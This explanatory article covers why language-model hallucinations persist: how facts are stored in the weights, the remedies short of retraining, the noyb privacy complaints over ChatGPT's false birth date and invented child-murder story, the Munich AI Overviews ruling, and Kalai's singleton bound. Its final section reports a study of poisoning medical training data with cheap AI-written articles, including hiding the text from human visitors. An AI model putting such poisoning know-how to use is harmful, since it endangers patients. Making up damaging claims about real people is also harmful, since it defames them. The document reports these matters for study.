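# Why hallucinations persist after retrieval and fine-tuning: the limits of correcting a language model without retraining it

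## How models store facts and how errors can be corrected

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one short piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions about history, law and medicine fluently, but some of the answers are false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also applies the word to logical contradictions, and its definition varies between benchmarks.

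The thorough fix would be full retraining, or training a new model from scratch on corrected data. For the largest models, this costs so much that developers rarely do it just to correct facts. Instead, they patch the existing model, and how well a patch works depends a good deal on where and how the model stores the fact.

### How text prediction leaves facts in the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model, to make the token that actually follows more probable. Many documents contain some version of "The capital of France is Paris", so after enough adjustments the model gives "Paris" a high probability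 after those words. In that sense the model has the fact, although nobody entered it directly. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, describes the strategies a model learns in training as inscrutable to its developers.

This procedure rewards likely text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model approximates the distribution of its training text, and they show that this alone produces errors even when the text contains none.

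The training text also stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021 and GPT-5's was September 2024. Since only training changes the weights, they contain nothing about later events. Training text covers some subjects later and more fully than others, so a model's knowledge of a topic may end well before the official cutoff.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits it into five tokens and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019 that researchers still like to take apart. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in material from the vector at "France" (but never from a later word). The feed-forward part works on each position separately.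 Both parts add their output to the vector already there:

x(new) = x(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into probabilities for the next token, and "Paris" should come out on top.

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights, and for some years nobody had much of an account of what they did. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, supplied the one that most later work starts from. Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward layer computes

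FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are two tables of weights with equally many rows. Each row of K is a "key", a pattern that the incoming vector matches strongly, weakly or not at all. The function f typically sets negative matches to zero. Each row of V is a "value", a vector that pushes the prediction towards certain words, and the layer adds up all its values, each in proportion to how well its key matched.

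"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text openings that matched the key best. They found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes"; in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its key's best example up to 3.5% of the time. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but for most values the two words differed.

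*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces how GPT-2 Medium processes prompts with the same form as the France example, for 47 countries. Feed-forward layers in roughly the first half of the model build up the vector at "France". Then seven attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), all in later layers, carry the capital from "France" to "is". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had found the same sequence in two larger models. They decoded words from the subject's vector and measured the share related to the subject. Switching off early feed-forward updates cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

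*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) gives a rival account of the same prompt, based mainly on the smallest GPT-2. It concludes that attention carries the word "France" itself to the end of the prompt, where a late feed-forward layer turns it into "Paris", like a call to a function get_capital(X). The two accounts partly overlap, since one of the attention heads in this study could also map countries to capitals on its own. All of these models are small and old, but Anthropic has traced a similar prompt in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first arrived internally at Texas and then combined it with something like "say a capital" to reach Austin, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*.

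### Why nobody can look up a fact and delete it

A language model produces an answer by combining many memories, so it has no single entry for the capital of France that someone could overwrite, as they could in a database. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and the layer summed their contributions to make its prediction. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in it.

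A language model is trained on far more facts than it has independent directions to encode them in, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) explains factual recall by the interference this overlap causes, an explanation that fits the data but is not proven. If the overlap is real, changing one fact will also disturb others whose directions overlap with it.

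Attention layers store facts too. Geva and colleagues (2023) found that for 30% to 39% of the answers that attention extracted, at least one attention head held the link between subject and answer in its own weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen models, a Chinese family, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do. This seems to conflict with a result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which used a Qwen model of the same size. The model learned 94% of new facts when only its feed-forward layers were trained, but 1% when only attention was trained. Perhaps the layers that learn new facts most easily are not the ones that matter most for recalling old facts.

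Theoretical work has not settled where models store facts either. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats it as established that facts are stored in feed-forward layers, and constructs such layers to store them as compactly as information theory allows. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a small artificial model in which the subject's initial vector stores the facts and the feed-forward layer only selects among them. After the researchers replaced all the facts and rebuilt the vectors to match, the unchanged layer still selected many of the correct answers. Even knowing reliably where a fact is stored might not help much in correcting it, because Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights outside the location identified by locating methods can also change the fact.

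### Five kinds of error

When a model names the wrong capital, it may have learned the error from its training text. In that case the training worked as designed, because a model trained to predict text learns claims that are repeated often, whether or not they are true.

A model can also guess when a fact was rare in its training text, producing the right type of answer without knowing the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

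A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot answer which famous band played its first gig there. The paper distinguishes such cases from facts the model has not stored by testing whether the model can complete the fact in something like its original context.

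A model's facts can be outdated because its training data ends at a cutoff date. Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana in September 2022, and a model with GPT-4's cutoff could not have learned of the change.

Finally, a model may misread the right document even when it is in the prompt. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that misreading, misremembering and trusting misinformation need different remedies, and they built simulated worlds in which software can check every answer. In their grid-shaped worlds, GPT-5.5 erred on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and on 25.3% of questions that required working out what an action would cause. The strongest models, then, have less trouble reading a stated value than working out what follows from it.

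You can't tell what caused a wrong answer from the answer alone. "Nur-Sultan", a former name of Kazakhstan's capital, could come from old training text or from an old web page that a search tool just fetched.

### The remedies short of full retraining

- An output filter is separate software that checks a finished answer and blocks or replaces it. The weights stay as they were, so the same falsehood can come out in a wording that the filter misses.
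- Fine-tuning continues training on a fairly small set of selected examples, often questions paired with good answers, and shifts the weights towards answering in that way. It leaves most of what pretraining put there, including false associations that no example touches.
- Model editing calculates a change to a small part of the weights so that one fact, or a batch of facts, comes out differently. It aims to leave every other fact alone, which can include facts that ought to change along with the edited one.
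- Continued pretraining runs text prediction again on a new body of documents, and can bring in a whole subject or a later cutoff. The goal is still likely text, and traces of the old documents remain in the weights.
- Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. It changes no weights, so an old or false association is still there to compete with the document.
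- Training to abstain rewards the model for declining when its answer would probably be wrong. It adds no knowledge, and at best turns a false answer into no answer.

Retrieval has the most components. Before users ask questions, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them by the words they contain or by vectors that represent their meaning. If the system uses a web search engine, this index already exists. The system turns each question into a query, sometimes after the model has rewritten it, and retrieves the passages that match best. It then adds them to the prompt alongside the question. The model predicts an answer the same way it does without retrieval, except that attention can now draw on the passages as well as the question.

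Each step can fail separately. The collection may lack the document, the search may rank the wrong passage first, or the model may misstate the right passage. Parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its weights alone, also matters for search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search for them efficiently.

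### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Most published hallucination rates are not comparable. Some count false answers, while others count claims that the supplied document does not support, even if they are true. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model got right before fine-tuning. The denominators also differ. One rate in *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes questions the model declined to answer. In AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 hard questions without search, the rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including declined questions.

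Different measures of a model's errors can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. A company fine-tunes a model and then gives it 100 questions, each with a document in the prompt. The model answers 60 correctly and 20 falsely, and declines 20. Of the correct answers, 12 come from the weights and have no support in the document. Of the false answers, 4 repeat a mistake in the document and the other 16 have no support in it. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 50 of the questions correctly, and it now answers 5 of those falsely.

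| Counted as hallucinations | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct answers lost in fine-tuning | 50 questions the model got right before | 10% |
| 20 false answers | all 100 questions | 20% |
| 20 false answers | 80 questions the model attempted | 25% |
| 28 answers without support in the document | 80 questions the model attempted | 35% |
| 20 false answers | 40 questions without a correct answer | 50% |

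Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so about half of all its responses were false, rather than four in five.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which is 12% out of 21%, or roughly 57%. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%.

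## False claims about real people: the privacy complaints against ChatGPT

European data protection law lets people require a company to correct false data about them. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna co-founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has filed two complaints based on that right against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The first concerned a wrong date of birth, and the second concerned a double murder that ChatGPT made up.

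### A wrong date of birth

noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for his birthday instead of replying that it did not know, as models often do with facts they have rarely read.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused because it could not correct the data. It could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. He had also asked what data OpenAI held on him, but received only his account information, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

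noyb based its case on three articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have false data about them corrected, which lawyers call rectification. Under Article 15, they can find out what data a company holds on them and where it came from.

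### Hiding an answer and changing the model

The narrowest output filter would withhold any finished answer that contains both Schrems's name and the wrong date. It would allow other answers about him, including those with a different wrong date. A rule written after DeepSeek-V3's first wrong birthday for Kalai would have missed the other two. A broader rule could cover any date of birth for that person, but it would have to detect every way of revealing one, including an age or a remark about a fortieth birthday.

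Filtering a name is cruder but more dependable. The software searches the question and the answer for the name and stops the exchange if it finds it. The filter blocks true statements as well as false ones, along with statements about anyone else who has the same name. If the person is a public figure, that is also a loss to everyone who wants to read about him.

Correcting the weights means changing the model so that it produces the right date without a filter. If OpenAI meant that nobody could change a single fact in a model, it overstated the difficulty, because researchers were already doing this in 2023. A developer still has reason to hesitate, because changing one fact can disturb others.

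A later commitment also weakens OpenAI's all-or-nothing account of filtering. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that in 2026 the company promised Canadian regulators, among other things, to test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives. The promise doesn't show that the models do refuse, and a model's refusal works differently from a filter. But a refusal limited to a date of birth is roughly what Schrems needed two years earlier.

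OpenAI can also remove some of a person's data from the text it uses to train later models. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) covers a separate complaint that began in the Netherlands. OpenAI told the complainant that its training data has no index by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. OpenAI found no instance of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, which does not change the weights of a model already in use.

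### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in December 2020, and that he was serving a 21-year sentence for murdering them and trying to murder the third. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. According to noyb (2025), the age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one.

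Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. On 20 March 2025, noyb took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gave accurate results about him, and to restrict the use of his data in the meantime.

By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had released a new model that searches the web when someone asks who a person is. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned a version it had since improved with online search. Search may be the right explanation, but it arrived at the same time as the new model, and either change could have ended the false story. Asking the new model the same question with search switched off would separate the two. TechCrunch (2025) asked ChatGPT the question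 more than once and got different answers, so search did not make it reliable about Holmen.

noyb pressed on because the false data might still be in the model. It gave two reasons in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Search may keep a falsehood out of the answers while leaving it in the system. ChatGPT also uses conversations for training by default, so the invented murders could themselves have become training text. noyb concluded that Holmen could not be sure of complete erasure unless OpenAI retrained the entire model. This sits oddly with its formal request, which was for fine-tuning.

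### Was the story ever stored?

noyb's argument assumes that there is something to erase. The weights may link Holmen's name to a murder, or ChatGPT may have made up the story on the spot. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis, treats all hallucinations as newly generated content and none of them as copies of false training data. As a general claim this goes too far, because models do repeat falsehoods from their training text. It could well be true of Holmen, about whom there was probably little text to learn from.

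The simplest way to check whether the model has stored the story about Holmen or is guessing is to ask the same question a hundred times, in new conversations and without search. If the story is stored, the answers should repeat the same pond, ages and prison sentence. If one answer describes Holmen as a footballer and the next as a politician, the model is guessing.

A guess can be stable too, though. The model might favour crime stories whenever it meets an unfamiliar Norwegian name, so the check needs a comparison group of invented names of the same type. Anyone with access to the weights can make the comparison exact, because the model assigns a probability to every word of the story. The number to look at is

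D = log P(story | Holmen's name) − average of log P(story | an invented name)

If D is near zero, the model would produce the same story about any stranger. If D is large, the weights link the story to Holmen's name, or perhaps to a real offender with a similar name, and a search of the training text might show which. Reversing the question, by describing the crime and asking for the father's name, would be less informative. The answer "Holmen" would be strong evidence that the link is stored, but a wrong name would prove little, since models often fail to recall stored facts in that direction.

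noyb's evidence for the murder story is a single conversation, which can't settle the matter. Outsiders may also have lost the chance to test the original model. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that OpenAI has retired the earlier ChatGPT models that it trained in breach of Canadian privacy law.

The true details are the best evidence that the model had stored something about Holmen. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* treats their origin as unexplained. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a reasonable guess for any Norwegian. Getting three sons right as well is harder to attribute to luck, although so many people ask ChatGPT about themselves that some details will match by chance. Even if the model was trained on a page about Holmen's family, it need not have been trained on one about a murder.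 The likeliest explanation seems to be that it recalled a few true fragments and invented the rest.

If that account is correct, noyb is right that the danger remains but proposes the wrong remedy. Weights that produced one false story can produce another whenever search is off or finds nothing. Deleting the story would not help, because the model never stored it as a separate item. Training the model to decline questions about people it has little information on would help more.

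Full retraining might make things worse for Holmen. Since March 2025, the BBC, TechCrunch and others have printed his name next to the murder story to report that it is false. Training data taken from today's web would contain the two together far more often than the old model's data could have.

### What regulators have accepted so far

The GDPR requires every *reasonable* step, so compliance depends largely on what is reasonable for a language model. noyb argues that the duty of accuracy covers data inside the system as well as data shown to users, and that a disclaimer about possible mistakes does not remove that duty. But a web search can stop a false answer today, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a new model.

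In May 2026, four Canadian regulators reported on their joint investigation of ChatGPT under Canadian privacy laws. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists web search among the improvements to accuracy, partly because users can check the sources. OpenAI now also uses web search to process correction requests. The model retrieves current public information about the person and answers from that.

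This makes correction depend on what is on the web. Someone whose date of birth is not online would have to publish it to get ChatGPT to state it correctly. It also doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't address noyb's objection about data inside the system.

The Irish regulator closed the Dutch case in 2025 as amicably resolved, after the complainant did not reply to its last letter. The closure settles little about accuracy, since the complaint concerned access to personal data and objection to its use in training. Italy's authority went furthest, temporarily restricting ChatGPT's data processing in 2023 and later fining OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

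Jansen questions whether an invented statement about someone counts as personal data at all. His answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that standard Holmen has a strong case, because ChatGPT gave his full name, real home town and a specific prison sentence, and presented them all as news.

Both noyb complaints have gone to the Irish regulator. OpenAI had moved its European users to an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, as ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. The Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. According to the last entry in noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the case reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator in January 2025. noyb tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway by arguing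 that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly did sales and made no real decisions about the model, but Ireland had taken the lead in that case too by June 2025.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. In autumn 2026, noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the birth-date complaint as pending, more than two years after filing. noyb also listed the Holmen complaint as pending that November, a year and eight months after it was filed.

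### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court moved faster, in a case about a falsehood from a search-connected system. In January 2026, two related publishing companies discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, were linking them to fraud. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete offered the German word for "scam" as the next search term. The overview for that search affirmed the accusation, with claims that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and kept changing its name.

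The first source the system listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company. So the error arose when the system combined its documents, regardless of what the weights contained about the publishers. Search had apparently stopped the false story about Holmen, but in this case it supplied the material for a false story about the publishers.

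LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Courts had treated search engines more leniently because they only point to what others have published, but in the Munich court's view, an overview weighs and combines pages into a new statement. Google had argued that users could check the links. The court replied that the possibility of checking does not excuse a false statement, and that Google could itself have compared the overview with the pages behind it. That comparison requires source pages, which an answer generated from the model's weights alone, like the one Holmen received, does not have.

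The court issued an interim ban on Google repeating eight statements about one publisher and seven about the other, including the claims about scams, subscription traps and changing names. It did not order Google to correct a model. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. The court did not ban a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because that is not damaging in itself and they had not shown it to be false. The ban rests on German law protecting a company's reputation, not on the GDPR, which protects only natural persons.

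Google had also argued that the problem was over. Its system had revised the text, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court held that this did not remove the risk, because the algorithms might show the old statements again and Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty. In June 2026 the company said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

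## Where the errors come from: rare facts and false training text

noyb could not establish whether ChatGPT had stored the murder story about Holmen or made it up on the spot. Researchers can study the two causes separately, by making assumptions about the training text or by controlling what goes into it. Kalai and colleagues assumed that every sentence in the text was true, and proved that ordinary pretraining would still tend to produce a model that states falsehoods. A team at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, planted falsehoods in the text and measured what came out.

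### Three wrong birthdays

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral thesis. Each chatbot gave a different title, with a wrong year and a different university.

Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern. In a plain-language account of their work, Kalai and colleagues compare this to sorting pet photos. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making mistakes, however advanced it was.

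### Why writing is at least as hard as classifying

The proof starts with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing valid statements. A model that writes only valid statements has, in effect, solved this task for everything it might have written. Kalai and colleagues express this idea as a formula linking the error rate in writing statements to the error rate in judging them.

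Every plausible statement of some kind is either valid, and belongs to the set V, or an error, and belongs to the set E. The training text contains only valid statements, and each statement x appears with some frequency p(x). The trained model produces x with probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

For the classification task, half of the statements come from the training text and half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can sort them by a simple rule: accept a statement if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Then

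err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The classifier can err by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. Half of the mix is spread evenly over E, the set of falsehoods, so each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mix. The classifier accepts a falsehood only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as it adds to the classifier's error rate.

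Suppose that the rejected truths make up 30% of the training text. They are then 15% of the mix, and the classifier sorts all of them wrongly. The model gives all rejected statements, true and false together, a total probability within δ of 30%. The truths among them receive very little of that, since each gets at most 1/|E| and there are at most |V| of them. The rest, at least 30% − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to falsehoods. The 30% is again twice the classifier's error. Adding the accepted falsehoods and the rejected truths gives the formula.

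The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. If we ignore leap years and the option of declining to answer, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the mix, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

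For a model that answers questions, only the middle term changes. It becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

where c stands for a question.

The formula is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 60% of the training text, but the model gives them only 50% of its probability. Scaling up their probabilities slightly would make the training text more probable, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which such scaling improves the model's training score, so δ is zero once scaling no longer helps. OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and reinforcement learning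 later made the match worse.

A classifier can fail for reasons other than rare facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which combine most of the letters, so it can miscount even though no fact is missing from its data. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A better model can fix this kind of error, but it can't infer a birthday it was never given.

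### What facts that appear once reveal

To apply the bound to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, nothing in the training can depend on the true date, so the date might as well be drawn after training ends. Any rule for accepting and rejecting dates will therefore do no better on that person than a coin toss.

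The remaining problem is to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, since nobody can count them directly. Alan Turing devised a method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, that estimates how much is missing from the number of items seen only once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%.

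The singleton rate, sr, applies this to training data. It is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the bound's second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points from that rate, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With 10 billion statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum rises to 19.3%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would get at most 20.1% wrong with 100 million statements, so the singleton rate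 is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In a text of 100 statements that mentions 20 people once each and ten celebrities eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the people appear only once.

The method behind the 20.1% figure memorises every date it has seen, even once, and errs only on people whose birthdays it has never seen. The bound therefore does not mean that the model is wrong about the people mentioned once. A real model may also forget a date it saw once, which would add to its errors.

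The error rate is also based on the assumption that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks about himself, as Holmen did, is usually asking about a person the text barely covers. For such questions, the error rate could be far above the singleton rate.

### How a model can escape the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers from a database and a calculator and declines everything else. Both escape the bound because they are badly calibrated, declining far more often than the training text does. Hallucinations follow from fitting the training text closely, so they are not inevitable for language models in general. The proof covers only models that fit the text closely, which in practice means pretrained models before any further training.

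The proof allows a pretrained model to decline sometimes. If the training text answers a question only 90% of the time, a calibrated model will also decline 10% of the time, whether or not it has the fact. People who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom publish a page to say so, so ordinary text contains few examples of declining when the answer is unknown. Later training could provide such examples, although Kalai and colleagues argue that exam-style grading discourages developers from providing them.

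*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on models simple enough to train by the thousand. Each model learned 10,000 film records, listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated its own. As the singleton rate, the share of records that appeared only once in training, rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller increase in false records is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

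Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some of the training examples. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small Google model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and late in training they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, with little change in how well the model completed facts when prompted. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10% only when it came early in training, and increased it when it came late.

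These experiments support the theory better than they support the remedy. The hallucination rate is calculated from statements the model produces unprompted, so a model can lower it by repeating the few biographies it has learned best, a tendency Miao and Kearns warn of. That would not help a user who asks about somebody else.

Training on fewer one-off facts would also lower the singleton rate, but Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that this has a drawback in science. The theory's first version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That assumption suits facts such as a novel's publication year, which can't be worked out from a rule. In chemistry, some untested formulas are more likely to be true than others,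 and a model can sometimes produce a true one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on scientific data with different shares of one-off facts. They asked the models for chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects, then checked the answers against results from after the models' cutoffs. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts made more correct discoveries, in both fields and both model families. The tendency to go beyond the text that leads to discoveries where there are patterns to follow also produces false birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern.

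### Errors on facts the model can state

The singleton bound is a minimum, and it leaves out many errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) prepared 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gives a description that fits two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. They also asked it separately about the decisive fact for each candidate.

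Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly, so lack of knowledge can't account for most of its errors on that setting. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, at most 5.5% of the errors came with wrong answers to both questions. Lack of knowledge still matters, because all the models erred more often when they had missed at least one of the separate questions.

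Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association overrides the description. If the description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, a model may still pick Einstein over Fermi because its training text often links Einstein with relativity. They could not inspect the models' training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which does not fit a simple preference for famous names.

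Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt almost eliminated the errors. Six of the eight combinations had none, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. This is encouraging for retrieval, at least when the prompt is certain to contain the right facts.

### One false token in 100,000

All of the theory so far assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2023 version, a fact is whatever the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so repeating a false claim from the training text isn't an error.

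Kalai and colleagues count such claims as errors but treat them only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) call these errors "more predictable and so less interesting". They may interest theorists less, but being predictable doesn't make them any safer for patients.

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues reported an experiment on learned falsehoods. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text. The team used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and mixed some of them into the data.

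The smallest amount of false text was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or 0.001%. This amounted to 2,000 articles about vaccines, and generating them all cost five dollars, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports. An attacker without access to the model could put such text on web pages that a developer might later collect for training. The text could even be hidden from human visitors, for example as black letters on a black background.

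Harmful content rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training text was false. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a press story, puts the share of harmful answers at over 7% at that dose, and at over 10% when the dose was ten times larger. The 4.8% could be an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If the 7% comes from the same test, harmful answers roughly tripled from a little over 2% on the first reading, but rose only from about 6.7% to 7% on the second. Either way, the false text affected the model even at a hundredth of a 0.1% dose.

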